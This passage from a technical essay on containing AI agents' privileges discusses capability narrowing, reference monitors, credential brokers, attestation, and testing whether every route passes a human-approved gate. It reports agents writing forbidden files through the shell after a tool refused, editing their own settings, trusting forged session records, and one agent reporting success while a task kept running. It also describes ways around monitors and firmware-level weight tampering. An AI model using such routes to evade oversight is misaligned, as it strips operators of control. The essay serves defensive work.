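| A, the fleet agent | Install approved application patches, restart | 1–300 | 18:00 |
| B, a patching agent | Install approved application patches | 1–40 | 15:00 |
| C, a helper | Install one named patch, once | 17 | 14:30 |

Each step satisfies the rule, so `Scope(C) ⊆ Scope(B) ⊆ Scope(A)`. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) extends this by induction to chains of any length, since each added link that obeys the rule can only keep the scope the same or shrink it.

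If B tries to let C restart host 17, the new capability is invalid because B doesn't hold that right, although A could have granted it. *AgentCap* (2026) treats such a request as malformed, so no policy setting can permit it. If planted instructions in a patch note lead C to ask to load a hypervisor configuration, C has no capability for that either, and neither A nor B could supply one. An operator who keeps top-level operations out of A's scope therefore also keeps them out of the scope of every agent that A creates, directly or through others.

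Cryptography can enforce the narrowing. Hegelich and colleagues borrow a method from macaroons, a credential format from 2014. It uses HMAC, a hash that also takes a secret key, and it makes the result of each step the key for the next:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  grant to A)
s1 = HMAC(s0, limits added for B)
s2 = HMAC(s1, limits added for C)
```

Only the checker has *K*. A holds *s0* and can compute *s1* from it, and B can compute *s2* from *s1*. C receives the list of limits and *s2* but cannot work backwards to *s1*, so it can add another limit but cannot drop one. The checker recomputes the chain from *K* and rejects the capability if the last value differs.

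*AgentCap* uses a separate signature at each step instead. Every time C uses its capability, the verifier traces it back to the original grant without relying on earlier results. At each step, it checks that the signature is valid, that the step narrows the authority passed on, and that nobody has revoked the step. If an engineer revokes A's grant at 14:10, C's capability stops working too. Microsoft's draft has no such rule, so a child agent can keep privileges after its parent's elevation ends.

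The set-inclusion test is only as reliable as the descriptions of the sets. If A's grant had read "install patches", without "application", it would have included patches to the hypervisor. A would have had top-level authority from the start, and every delegation below it would still have passed the test. Services also need to share a definition of each scope before they can compare two scopes. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, report that services have no shared vocabulary for this, and that no production-ready standard lets each service along a chain from A to B to C trace the authority back to a person. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes narrowing at each step as an intuition shared by a small number of early proposals, not a settled consensus.

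Narrowing also leaves open what B may do while A is under suspicion but still holds its grant. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) separates the authority an agent has received from the part it may currently use, and argues that a system needs an explicit rule for restricting the usable part before revocation. In the fleet, the cautious rule would suspend B and C as soon as A came under suspicion, which would leave some patches half-finished.

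### A monitor that agents cannot rewrite

Some component still has to check the capabilities. Hegelich and colleagues built ActiveSecHarness, a control program for coding agents, around a monitor whose rules no agent output can change. A model can propose any action but cannot define its own authority.

The design's four runtime rings differ from Microsoft's. Ring 0 contains only the monitor, and the human operator is in Ring 1. Ring 2 is for privileged helpers, such as an agent that coordinates others or tests a network for weaknesses. Ring 3 is for ordinary workers, which start without network access and can use only their own project's files. No agent can enter Ring 0, even with human approval, because Ring 0 is a program, not a level of access that someone could grant.

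A Ring 2 helper works under a short-lived grant that lists its tools, file locations, programs and network addresses, along with an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. A security tester, for example, might have a grant that covers only a laboratory's addresses. When an agent calls a tool, the monitor goes through seven steps:

1. It verifies the capability's HMAC chain, its expiry time and a nonce that prevents reuse.
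2. It hashes the tool's code again and compares the result with the hash from when the operator registered the tool.
3. It refuses the kinds of action that the agent's recent reading rules out. An agent that has read a secret, for instance, loses network access.
4. It checks where the data in shared files came from.
5. It runs fixed checks on archives, programs, passwords, network addresses and file locations.
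6. It runs the tool with limited memory and processor time, and without passwords left over in the environment.
7. It searches the output for secrets and writes a log entry.

Two narrow capabilities can add up to a broad one, and the third and fourth steps cover this weakness. One agent may read a password and write it into a notes file, and a second may read the notes and send them to an approved website. Each action is within its agent's scope. The monitor labels the file as sensitive when the first agent writes it. The second agent inherits the label when it reads the file and can no longer send anything out.

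Hegelich and colleagues tested the monitor on 132 attacks and 120 ordinary programming tasks:

| Method | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks refused | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of forbidden text patterns | 58 of 132 | 0 of 120 | 7.1 microseconds |
| Small language model as judge | 132 of 132 | 118 of 120 | 142.3 milliseconds |
| Monitor, first test | 124 of 132 | 0 of 120 | 31.5 microseconds |
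| Monitor, after changes | 132 of 132 | 0 of 120 | 31.5 microseconds |

Three of the eight attacks that the monitor first missed could not have done any harm in its sandbox. The researchers wrote five new rules for the other five and reran the same attacks, so the perfect score in the last row mainly confirms that the new rules work on the cases that prompted them. The first test is a better measure of the monitor's performance. The researchers also compared the monitor with a weak language model of 4 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that a frontier model would refuse far fewer ordinary tasks.

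A second test used 12 attacks of five steps each and 12 ordinary jobs of the same length. A policy that judged each step separately missed four attacks. A cruder rule, which locked an agent once it had read anything untrusted, stopped every attack but also blocked 10 of the 12 jobs. The monitor's labels stopped all the attacks and let all the jobs finish, though 12 of each is a small sample.

In both tests the monitor mostly judged descriptions of tool calls, and no live attacker tried to get past it. The results support its rules and its speed, but they don't show that it is safe from tampering by an agent with a foothold on the host. The monitor is software and depends on the layers beneath it. A human in Ring 1 can also waive some of the checks, so the design keeps a witness for exceptions.

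### Credential brokers

A monitor's refusal does little if the agent knows a password that works somewhere else. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 45.6 per cent of organisations run their agents on shared API keys, which are passwords for programs. A credential broker holds such secrets and uses them for the agent, so the agent never sees them.

*Airlock* (2026) gives the agent fake credentials, which are useless if leaked. The agent puts them in its requests, and a supervisor in a separate confidential virtual machine replaces them with real ones if the destination is on an approved list. *aiAuthZ* (2026) ranks three ways to stop agents from bypassing a gateway that checks their tool calls. Scanning the agent's settings for tools that avoid the gateway is the weakest. Putting the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway is better. Using a broker is the strongest,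 because a tool that bypasses the gateway then has no secret to use.

*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a broker for healthcare agents. An audit had found the agents' keys scattered across start-up scripts and settings files. The broker runs in its own container beside each agent, adds the key to each outgoing request, and limits the rate, size and destination of requests. In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) extend the idea to remote logins, where the broker runs the permitted command itself. They built a prototype in Rust and set out a plan for evaluating it.

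Brokers prevent theft better than misuse. An attacker who hijacks the healthcare agent doesn't get the keys but can still send requests through the broker. The fleet's signing service limits such misuse by passing only restart commands to the BMCs unless an engineer has signed the command.

### Agent Authenticator

A broker's store of passwords is still worth attacking, because a stolen password works for anyone who has it. In *Agent Authenticator*, Ganesan (2026) proposes giving agents something closer to the passkeys that people use on websites. A passkey is a private key, usually kept in secure hardware, that works for only one site. The site sends a challenge, the browser adds the site's address, and the device signs both. A fake site can't trick the user into signing for a bank's address, because the user doesn't supply the address.

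In Ganesan's design, the keys are held by an authenticator, a background program that runs in a separate privilege domain from the agent. On a laptop, this means outside the agent's user account or sandbox. The runtime takes over the browser's role and reads the destination's address from the live encrypted connection. The model can request an action but cannot choose the address that goes into the signature. If planted instructions send the agent to an attacker's server, the authenticator has no key for that server, and a signature captured there would not work anywhere else.

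A person sets the limits in a mandate, a signed statement of which services the agent may use, which actions it may take, until when, and whether it may delegate. Routine requests need no further approval. If the mandate marks an action as sensitive, the authenticator sends a summary to the person's phone or other device, and the person approves it with an ordinary passkey. The passkey signs a hash of the action, the address, the service's challenge and a counter, so the approval is valid for only one action and nobody can replay it. Microsoft's draft lacks a format this precise for its witness.

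Services also learn how well the agent's key is protected, on a scale that hides the differences between manufacturers:

| Assurance level | Where the key is |
|---|---|
| AL3 | In a TEE that also isolates and measures the agent's runtime |
| AL2 | In secure hardware such as a TPM, with ordinary host software around it |
| AL1 | In the platform's key store without hardware isolation, or replaced by a cloud provider's identity for the program |
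| AL0 | In ordinary software |

A service might require AL2 and a human's approval to publish a software package. Like other machine attestation, AL2 does not show whether the action is a good idea.

Ganesan has not built a full version and reports no measurements, but considers five real incidents and judges that the design would have blocked three and contained two. In one, malicious versions of the Nx programming package collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines in 2025. Ganesan argues that with the authenticator, those machines would have had no credentials on disk to collect. That seems right for machines that had switched over completely, though older services that accept only passwords would still need a broker.

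The design does not defend against attackers with administrator or kernel privileges on the machine where the authenticator runs. The fleet agent has these privileges on every server it patches, so the operator would have to run the authenticator on a machine outside the fleet. Even then, the authenticator would restrict how the agent uses an administrator's account but would not reduce the account's privileges.

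### Servers without an operator login

At least two large companies have gone further and run production servers that their own administrators cannot log in to.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, states that no person or system has any way to log in to the hosts of its Nitro System or read the memory of customers' virtual machines. Even the most privileged operators can maintain a server only through a limited set of administrative commands. AWS authenticates and logs each command, and none gives access to customers' data. Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, adds that the hypervisor has no shell or interactive debugger and that operator access ended when Nitro launched in 2017.

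The hosts are also unusually passive. AWS's *Passive communications design* explains that Nitro components never open outbound connections in normal operation. One hardened service listens for commands, checks their parameters, acts on them and returns the results. An intruder inside a component therefore has no routine outbound connections to hide among.

When a subtle fault appears on a production host, AWS engineers cannot log in to examine it, so they have to reproduce it with the customer's help on separate hardware. AWS considers this the better trade-off and accepts that it must test more thoroughly before each release.

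Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a design published in 2024, handles requests too demanding for an iPhone's own AI models. Apple left out remote shells and debugging tools to protect users' data even from staff dealing with an outage, because limits on emergency access are very hard to enforce once someone is using it. Instead of a general-purpose log, each server has a fixed set of audited records that may leave it. A server runs only code that Apple has signed for that machine, and nobody can add to the approved code while the server is running. The user's phone checks the server's attestation before sending it anything.

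In 2026 Apple began running the same service on Google's servers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* extends the rule against privileged access to everything from the firmware to the applications. For components that could leak users' data, it also requires attestation from at least two roots of trust made by independent companies, so forging the evidence would take more than one extracted key. Apple planned to introduce these protections gradually during a preview that summer.

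Both companies wrote these accounts themselves and profit from being believed. AWS has some outside support from the security company NCC Group, which reviewed Nitro in 2023 and, in a passage AWS quotes, found no gaps "as a matter of design" that would compromise AWS's claims. A design review is weaker evidence than a test of the servers in use, but it is more than most operators can offer.

AWS and Apple set out to remove the authority to read customers' data, which is narrower than removing top-level authority. AWS still has commands that start, stop and maintain servers. An agent with access to those commands could interrupt many customers' work without reading any of their memory. A fleet operator who copied the approach would have to check what each remaining command would let an agent do.

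### Who signs the next version

All of these systems will need updates, so somebody must be able to replace the part that enforces the limits. Apple's devices trust only server software that Apple has approved, including on Google's machines, and whoever controls Apple's signing key decides what "no privileged access" will mean in the next release. NCC Group reviewed AWS's claim that no employee can deploy code directly onto hosts. New code still reaches the hosts indirectly, and the people who approve it hold the authority that was removed from the hosts. Hegelich and colleagues themselves added five rules to their supposedly immutable monitor.

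The need for a witness has therefore moved to the update path. An agent that could write an update and get it signed would control every host from its next restart, without logging in to any of them.

Supporters of removal accept this but argue that updates are much better suited to witnessing. An update is complete before it takes effect and is the same for every host, so reviewers can take it apart, run it on a spare machine and spend a week on it. The engineer on call has only a few minutes to judge one configuration for forty hosts while their users complain about slow traffic. Outsiders can sometimes review updates too. Apple, for example, publishes its server software for inspection.

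The component that remains at the top can also be small enough to analyze, as Anderson wanted. In 2026 AWS introduced the Nitro Isolation Engine, a part of the hypervisor that isolates virtual machines from each other. Wilson reports about 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof that it isolates them correctly. The proofs cover the core operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and AWS notes that they assume the compiler and hardware are correct. Few companies could afford to verify a whole operating system this way, or to repeat the work for every configuration file that an agent submits.

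The reply is convincing about inspection but less so about how often updates will be needed and how many hosts a mistake will reach. Updates are rare only if the designers foresaw what operators would need. Each missing command becomes a request for a new release, and an operator who receives many such requests will be tempted to add a command that can do anything. A mistake in an update also reaches every host instead of the forty affected by the engineer's mistake, so the reviewers' extra time has to prevent enough mistakes to make up for the difference.

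In the fleet, removing top-level authority would change what the agent requests. The hosts would stop accepting hypervisor configuration files from anyone, including the signing service. Instead, they would accept a command to connect a given network card to a given virtual machine, and the host's own code would write the configuration, always with the setting that confines the card to that machine's memory. The agent could have a capability for this command on its forty hosts and fix the slow traffic in seconds, without waking an engineer. Connecting a card would no longer be a top-level operation, because the agent would have no way to ask for an unconfined one. The human witness would no longer have to check submitted files for a missing line.

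Someone still has to write that command and extend it when the operator buys a type of card it doesn't support. The agent can draft the change, but engineers have to review and sign it on machines the agent cannot alter. The agent currently patches the build server, which turns the reviewed source code into the program that the hosts run, so the operator would first have to take that server off the agent's list.

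## Whether every route to the top passes the gate

Taking the build server off the agent's list closes one route to the hosts. The operator found that route by asking where a host's code comes from, and there may be others that nobody has looked for. An engineer's signature, a security chip and an attested checker each limit the agent only if it has no other route to the top level.

Microsoft's draft specification claims that the rule against agents in runtime Ring 0 prevents any compromised agent from obtaining hypervisor privileges. The hypervisor is presumably Microsoft's Agent Hypervisor, so the claim would not cover the hypervisors on the fleet's servers. Even for the Agent Hypervisor, "any compromised agent" must include one that runs an attacker's code, and that agent has no reason to send a request that the rule would block.

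### Where Microsoft's toolkit enforces its rules

Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, a page in the toolkit's documentation, describes the toolkit as application-layer middleware, meaning code that sits between an agent and the tools it calls. Microsoft states that the toolkit does not provide kernel or hardware isolation. In the simplest deployment, the agent and the checks share a single process, so the code that refuses Ring 0 at runtime sits in memory that the same process may be able to change. An agent that acts only through the toolkit is always refused Ring 0. If the agent can run its own code in that process, it could alter the check or call the operating system directly, and the toolkit would have no record of the call.

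Microsoft therefore recommends the toolkit as one layer among several, and relies on containers, network rules and cloud permissions to catch escape attempts. A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and the network. If the operator puts the agent in one container and the toolkit in another, and lets the agent's container connect only to the toolkit's, the agent can no longer edit the checks or reach a tool without passing them. Both containers still share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw or a careless setting could undo the separation. Containers on the fleet agent's own servers add very little, because the agent has administrator rights on the hosts. The toolkit would have to run on a machine that the agent does not administer.

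The operator also has to configure the toolkit properly. If a developer loads no policies, the policy evaluator allows every action, although the dashboard may still show the agent as "governed". The evaluator does deny access when it hits an error. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* credits outside testers at Periculo with finding this gap and some related ones. A developer may leave a permissive mode on in production, or register a tool under a name that no rule mentions. A rule can also miss agents if it matches only one identifier prefix, because the Python and .NET versions of the toolkit use one prefix and the TypeScript, Rust and Go versions use another. Strict mode, which denies everything that no rule allows, closes most of these gaps.

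The ring rule and the policy evaluator are in different packages, so an empty policy would not by itself open runtime Ring 0. But operators can install the packages separately, and Microsoft's minimal set-up includes only the evaluator, so it has no rings. An operator who had read the draft's claim could easily assume the ring rule was in force.

A more basic limitation is that the toolkit checks actions one at a time. In Microsoft's example, an agent that is allowed to read a database and send chat messages can post the customer list to a public channel without breaking a rule. Agents also keep credentials between tasks. If an agent receives an e-mail token for one task, an attacker who takes over the agent during the next task gets the e-mail access too. Microsoft plans to add checks on whole sequences of actions and automatic revocation of credentials between tasks.

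The fleet agent's ordinary permissions to read a settings file and open a network connection could be enough to reach the top level. If the file contains a BMC password, the agent can change a server's firmware without performing any action that the operator has flagged as administrative. This leaves the draft with a narrower claim, that an agent acting only through a correctly configured toolkit cannot obtain runtime Ring 0 from that toolkit.

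### Coding agents compared with operating systems

Microsoft's toolkit is an add-on, and many agents run without it. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined how much protection agents already have built in. "Ring 0" in the title is a metaphor for how the model's output carries the full authority of the user who started the agent, whether that output was prompted by the user, a web page or a downloaded extension.

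The researchers took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for a counterpart to each in agents' documentation and source code and in the research literature. Because they started from textbooks rather than papers about agents, they could record protections that agents lack altogether.

| Verdict | Mechanisms | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | 11 | Works in essentially the same way |
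| Degraded | 26 | Exists, but depends on the model's compliance or on a check that another path avoids |
| Mutated | 14 | Exists but behaves differently, such as an audit log that the agent can rewrite |
| Missing | 65 | No counterpart found |

Li and colleagues consider "degraded" the most dangerous verdict, because the system still looks protected. Only four of the 11 intact mechanisms are protections, and all four sit between the agent and its host: hooks that intercept tool calls, separate address spaces, virtualization and sandboxing. The researchers found no privilege rings, quotas or extension signatures inside the agent.

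When Anderson's three requirements were applied to common defences, rules written into a model's prompt failed all three, because the model receives them together with the untrusted text they are meant to control. Checks outside the model, such as hooks and sandboxes, can be tamper-proof and impossible to bypass, but only on the paths they cover.

The researchers judged 84 of the 116 mechanisms by reading documents and designs, and for these "missing" means only that they found nothing. They tested 25 mechanisms in running agents: 16 behaved as predicted, 7 needed a more exact description, and 2 moved from "missing" to "degraded". That is a good record for the desk analysis, but the researchers chose mechanisms that a test could settle, so results for the rest might differ.

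### Thirteen experiments on three agents

The tests covered Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. All three used the same model, gpt-6.1-sol, and ran in a fresh container with no internet access. In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued the agent's own tool calls, which showed whether the runtime would block an action regardless of the model's behavior. In others, the model generated the calls, and the researchers repeated each setting five times. They judged results by inspecting the container afterwards, and counted a block only after confirming that the agent had attempted the action.

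| Boundary | What held in code | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| Writing outside the project's directory | Gemini CLI's file tool refused in every mode | In bypass mode, shell commands could write there under all three agents |
| Connecting to an internal host | The built-in fetch tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked the address | Shell commands could connect under all three |
| Changing the agent's own settings | Nothing in bypass mode | All three could write their settings file, and Gemini CLI could in its "edits" mode too |
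| Resuming a saved session | The old permission mode did not carry over | All three accepted a forged record as a message from the user |
| Reports from helper agents | Claude Code and Gemini CLI stopped a forged sender label from passing as genuine | Codex CLI did not |
| Stopping a task | Codex CLI stopped it precisely | Claude Code reported success while the process kept running, and Gemini CLI had no stop tool |

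In these agents, a check usually applies to one tool, not to the whole process. Gemini CLI's model wrote the forbidden file through the shell in all five of its runs, in four of them after the file tool had refused. No attacker was involved. The model could finish its task with another tool, so an incomplete gate can fail without anyone trying to defeat it.

The file writes can fairly be defended on the grounds that bypass mode is the least restrictive setting and operators who choose it know what they are giving up. In its other modes, Codex CLI uses a sandbox enforced by the kernel, and Claude Code asks for approval. This defense is weaker for helper agents, which could write outside the directory exactly when their parent could, in every mode and in all 45 runs. Nothing narrowed the parent's authority when it was passed on, whereas a capability system would have required narrowing it.

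Two of the smaller experiments matter for a gate with a witness. In the first, the agents accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 runs, but a false date in a note had no effect in 30 runs because the agents checked the system clock. A gate should therefore compare an approval's deadline with its own clock and ignore any time that the agent supplies. In the second, under all three agents, one process could read secrets held by another process of the same user. When asked to read such a secret, the model printed the value in five of five runs under Codex CLI and four of five under Claude Code, but masked it every time under Gemini CLI. An agent could therefore read a signing key held by a process that shares its account.

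Claude Code and Codex CLI can also have a second model judge an action before it runs. Li and colleagues tested these monitors with five kinds of failed reply, including an empty one and a dropped connection, and both blocked the action every time. But both monitors read text that the agent writes, and Codex CLI stores its monitor's verdict in a file that the agent can change. The researchers chose not to search for text that would get a monitor to approve a harmful action, so the results don't show that the monitors can resist an attack.

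The results apply to particular versions of three products, running without their interactive screens. The researchers have notified the vendors, and some of the behaviour may change.

### Escalation and authority granted too broadly

Few of these results are privilege escalation. When a coding agent writes a file through the shell, the kernel checks the user's permissions and correctly allows it. The operator granted that authority by starting the agent under that account, and the file tool's refusal only made the grant look smaller. The contractor's agent on the Pentagon's network had administrative credentials from the beginning, and the fleet agent had them too when it held the BMC passwords. The forged session record comes closer to escalation, because text the user never wrote gains the authority of the user's instructions.

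The two problems need different remedies. A gate can refuse an agent that asks for more authority, but it has no effect on authority that the agent already holds and can use elsewhere. The four designs therefore do very differently on the routes described so far:

| Route | Human witness | Separate hardware | Attested runtime | Removal of authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolkit runs with no policy | No, because no request reaches the engineer | No | Yes, when the verifier compares the policy's hash | Yes, because the agent has no top-level credential to use |
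| Shell writes what the file tool refused | No, because no request reaches the engineer | No | Yes, at the tool call, if the agent has no other way out | Yes, at the kernel's permission check |
| Agent changes its own settings | No, because no request reaches the engineer | Only at a restart, and only if the measurements cover the file | Yes, at the tool call | Yes, if another account owns the file |
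| Agent reads another program's secret | No | Yes, if the key never leaves the chip | Yes, if the secret stays in a TEE that the agent cannot enter | Yes, because a broker on another machine holds the secret |
| Session resumes with a forged record | Yes, at the signature, if the record leads to a top-level request | No | Only if the policy forbids the resulting call | Yes, at the first call outside the agent's scope |

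Removal works best here partly because most of the cases began with an excessive grant. If an attacker gains authority by exploiting a kernel flaw, the operator has no grant to withdraw. A witness on another machine is then more useful, provided that the server's hardware still requires the witness's signature.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was escalation, because OpenAI's agents entered another company's systems without its permission. A human witness for top-level operations would have stopped it only if OpenAI's gate had classed the connection to an outside company as top-level. A root of trust on OpenAI's servers would not have stopped it, because an agent can attack a website from a machine with genuine firmware. An attested runtime could have blocked the first connection if its policy listed the permitted addresses. A capability like the one in Hegelich and colleagues'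 design, which confines a security tester to a laboratory's addresses, could also have blocked it. Either would have worked only if all the agents' traffic had to pass through the check.

Hugging Face's own gates are a separate matter. An operator cannot assume that it runs every agent trying to reach its top privilege level, so every rule about agents must also cover those run by others. This is a reason to put the fleet's gate in the hosts, which refuse any file without the signing service's signature, rather than in one known agent's runtime.

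### Routes beneath the gate

Every check described so far is a program, and its decision is stored in memory that other parts of the server may be able to change. In October 2026, the firmware-security company Eclypsium published a study of such changes that it had carried out with NVIDIA. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) introduced the study on Eclypsium's website. CNN described the experiments in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, published by Scripps News.

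The researchers remotely altered a model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, on an NVIDIA computing platform. One altered model gave a far higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another scenario, a model told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the user saw no sign of it.

The attacker needed network access to a BMC or to a data processing unit (DPU), a separate computer that helps to run a data centre, and certain security settings had to be off. NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protections block the attack. Eclypsium agrees that protections exist but says that they depend on how operators configure them. Eclypsium sells products for securing this layer, so it has a commercial interest in the danger, but NVIDIA did not dispute that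 the attack works.

An attacker with that access would not need to submit a request. The DPU can change code as well as data, so the attacker could alter the program that checks the engineer's signature, and the engineer would see nothing. The attacker could also alter the agent's model so that a previously reliable agent starts sending the engineer plausible requests for dangerous changes. A root of trust that had checked the server at start-up would still report the right firmware, because the change would exist only in memory. A TEE could prevent a device from accessing the protected program's memory. Taking the DPU and BMC credentials away from the agent would stop the attack earlier, at the login.

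The fleet agent's original request could create a similar opening even without an attacker, because an engineer who approves an unconfined network card also approves a route that bypasses the gate.

These lower routes are often open. According to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026), researchers at Lava found 36,872 BMCs reachable from the public internet, 24,650 of which returned password-derived material before login.

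Other chips can act as confused deputies too. The New Indian Express' *AI chips inside everyday devices emerge as new cyber risk* describes tests by two American universities on AI accelerators, the chips that run machine-learning tasks in phones and other devices. Malicious applications could get six of the seven accelerators to carry out privileged operations. The kernel may correctly refuse such an application, but the accelerator works outside many of the kernel's controls. The affected chips are in small devices, so the finding does not transfer directly to a server fleet. Still, an operator should check whose requests each chip with its own access to memory will carry out.

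### Flaws in roots of trust

A root of trust should catch altered firmware, but it has bugs of its own. MacDonald and colleagues used language-model agents to look for them in three open-source projects: Caliptra, OpenPRoT, and OpenTitan, a security chip that Google's Chromebooks use. In their system, MJOLNIR, one agent first summarises a project's design and the attacks it should withstand. Others then examine the source files, a sceptical reviewer discards weak findings, and another agent tries to reproduce the rest in the project's own test system without changing the code under test.

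The 64 previously unknown bugs came from six bodies of code:

| Code examined | Confirmed findings |
|---|---|
| Caliptra's main firmware | 37 |
| Caliptra's control-processor firmware and protocols | 9 |
| Caliptra's component for deriving other chips' identities | 0 |
| OpenTitan's first updatable boot stage | 3 |
| OpenTitan's chip design | 5 |
| OpenPRoT's platform services | 10 |

The figure of 37 comes from nine scans with three models, and the researchers did not remove repeats between scans, so the number of distinct bugs is probably lower. The count also includes missing safeguards against physical attacks, so not every finding is a way to take over a server. The researchers ran their demonstrations in simulators and on test systems, not on the chips themselves.

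The label "confirmed" also calls for some caution. Caliptra's maintainers judged the findings without knowing which system or model had produced them. On the 56 findings that more than one maintainer judged, they agreed only 51 per cent of the time, no better than chance. One counted missing safeguards as bugs, while another gave more weight to whether an attacker could exploit the flaw alone. The researchers settled the 26 disputes by rereading the code, and decided 20 of them in favour of a real bug.

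MacDonald and colleagues disclosed the bugs to the projects before submitting their paper, and are withholding the details while the maintainers prepare fixes. Updates can fix flaws in firmware, but not in the design or read-only start-up code of a chip that has already been manufactured. The five findings in OpenTitan's chip design therefore matter most for chips that already exist.

Since the new bugs are secret, the best guide to the kinds of flaw is a list of 34 older ones in Caliptra's core firmware, which the maintainers fixed from April 2026 onwards. Five have public security advisories, 22 were fixed without one, and the other seven fixes added hardening, such as erasing keys from memory after use. In 15 of the 34, the code failed at something a gate exists to do. It omitted a permission check, authenticated a caller poorly, checked a signature incompletely, or left time for data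 to change between being checked and being used.

The most serious advisory, rated high, described a way to bypass the authentication of a firmware update. In five other bugs, certain commands lacked a check on the caller's privilege level that comparable commands had. This is the same mistake the coding agents made, but in a component that everything above it has to trust. If the fleet's root of trust had such a flaw, the engineer's signature would protect nothing on an affected server after its next start. Apple's requirement for two roots of trust from independent makers addresses this risk well.

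Three production projects already run MJOLNIR on proposed code changes, and it examined more than 800 in four months. To estimate how much it misses, the researchers had it scan a version of Caliptra that still contained the 34 known bugs. It found 17 with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 10 with the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared with 12 and 7 for the best simpler method. With Flash, it initially found 18, but its own reviewer dismissed eight. Results also varied. Across five scans of Caliptra's main firmware, 16 of the 25 issues appeared in only one.

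Attackers can use the same methods. The source code is open, MJOLNIR is public, and a scan of Caliptra's main firmware costs about $8 to $180 and usually takes around two hours. Defenders have the advantage while a design is still in development, because they can scan every change and fix flaws before the chip is made. Once servers are installed, attackers probably have the advantage, because they need only one flaw and a few hours, while firmware updates reach operators slowly.

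The tool also assumes that the code it examines contains no text meant to mislead it. This assumption does not hold in the fleet, where the agent drafts some of the code that the hosts will run. A clean scan of the agent's own changes should never replace the engineers' review, and MacDonald and colleagues recommend the tool only as a supplement to such review.

### A test of complete mediation

A test that sends forbidden requests to the gate shows only that the gate refuses requests. To test complete mediation, an operator has to start from the things that must not change and try every way of changing them. For the fleet, the list might begin like this:

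| Protected state | Routes to try without an approval |
|---|---|
| Hypervisor configuration | The normal command, a direct edit of the file, a recovery image, a restored backup |
| Firmware and its settings | The host's update tool, the BMC, the DPU |
| Signing service's keys and lists | Its interface, its database, its backups, the administrator's account beneath it |
| Hosts' next software release | The source code, the build server, the signing step |
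| Agent's own rules | Its settings, saved sessions, stored notes, helper agents |

To extend the second column, the operator can ask Saltzer and Schroeder's question about O'Hara for each state. The operator keeps asking who can change the permissions until no new names appear, and counts each name as a route. The operator must also do this for start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance.

The method of *Ring-0 by Default* suits the next stage. A script replaces the model and uses the agent's real accounts and credentials to attempt each change on a spare set of machines. It should try the change with an expired approval, with an approval for another host, and with no approval. It should also try with the policy file missing, with the gate switched off, from a resumed session, and through a helper agent. A script is better than a model here because it reliably makes every attempt. In the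 internal-host experiment, Claude Code's model never attempted the connection in its five runs, so an observer who watched only those runs might have wrongly concluded that the runtime would block it.

Each attempt needs two controls. The operator has to confirm that the script attempted the change and that the same change succeeds with a valid approval. Otherwise, a misspelt command would count as a successful defence. The evidence should come from the host's state, preferably through a root of trust or a separate reader of the flash memory. The toolkit's audit log is not enough because, as Microsoft explains, it records what an agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, but not what happened afterwards.

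The test fails if even one attempt reaches the highest privilege level without an approval, however many others the gate blocked. Averaging the results would be misleading, because an agent needs only one open route.

Runs with a real model come last, to look for routes that are missing from the table. They give weaker evidence, because a model may behave differently next time. If a model finds no route in *n* independent runs, the upper end of the 95 per cent interval that Li and colleagues use for its true rate of success is

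`3.84 / (n + 3.84)`

For five clean runs, this is 43 per cent. An operator who wants it below 1 per cent needs about 380 clean runs, and the figure holds only for that model, those tasks and that configuration.

A test script can try only known flaws, so the result also depends on the kernel, the BMC firmware and the root of trust beneath the gate. The operator should record their versions with the result and repeat the test when any of them changes. The first test will probably find an ordinary way around the gate. In this fleet, it could be the laptop on which the engineer reads approval requests, if the agent still installs that laptop's patches.

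## Whether the witness is independent and sees the real change

Suppose the operator stops the agent from patching the engineer's laptop, and further tests find no way around the gate. Every top-level change in the fleet now needs a witness's approval. That approval protects nothing if the witness has seen a false description of the change. Operators often respond by adding a second witness, but this helps only if the same thing doesn't mislead both.

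### Two witnesses with one source

Suppose a dangerous request goes to two witnesses, and the gate opens only if both approve. The first wrongly approves with probability *p* and the second with probability *q*. If their mistakes are independent, the request passes with probability *pq*.

Now add a shared cause, such as a false description that both witnesses read. It occurs with probability *c*, and when it does, it misleads both. The probability that both fail becomes

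`c + (1 − c)pq`

| Witnesses | Chance that each fails independently | Shared cause *c* | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025, or 1 in 400 |
| One | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.069, or 1 in 14 |
| Two | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.0225, or 1 in 45 |
| Three | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.0201, or 1 in 50 |
| Two | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0201, or 1 in 50 |
| Two | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0125, or 1 in 80 |

Safety engineers call this common-cause failure. A shared cause that occurs only 2 per cent of the time makes a joint failure nine times as likely. The second witness is still worth having, since one witness would fail three times as often as two. But adding a third witness, or training each witness to be five times as careful, would reduce joint failures very little. Halving how often the shared cause occurs would reduce them more than both of those measures combined.

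The formula treats the shared cause as random, which suits equipment faults better than attacks. If both witnesses read the same web page and an attacker controls it, *c* is close to 1 for that attacker's request, however rarely the page has failed before. An operator therefore can't estimate *c* from past records. It is more useful to list everything the witnesses have in common, including the text they read, the program that displays it, the maker of their devices and the administrators who can change any of these.

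### The Bybit theft

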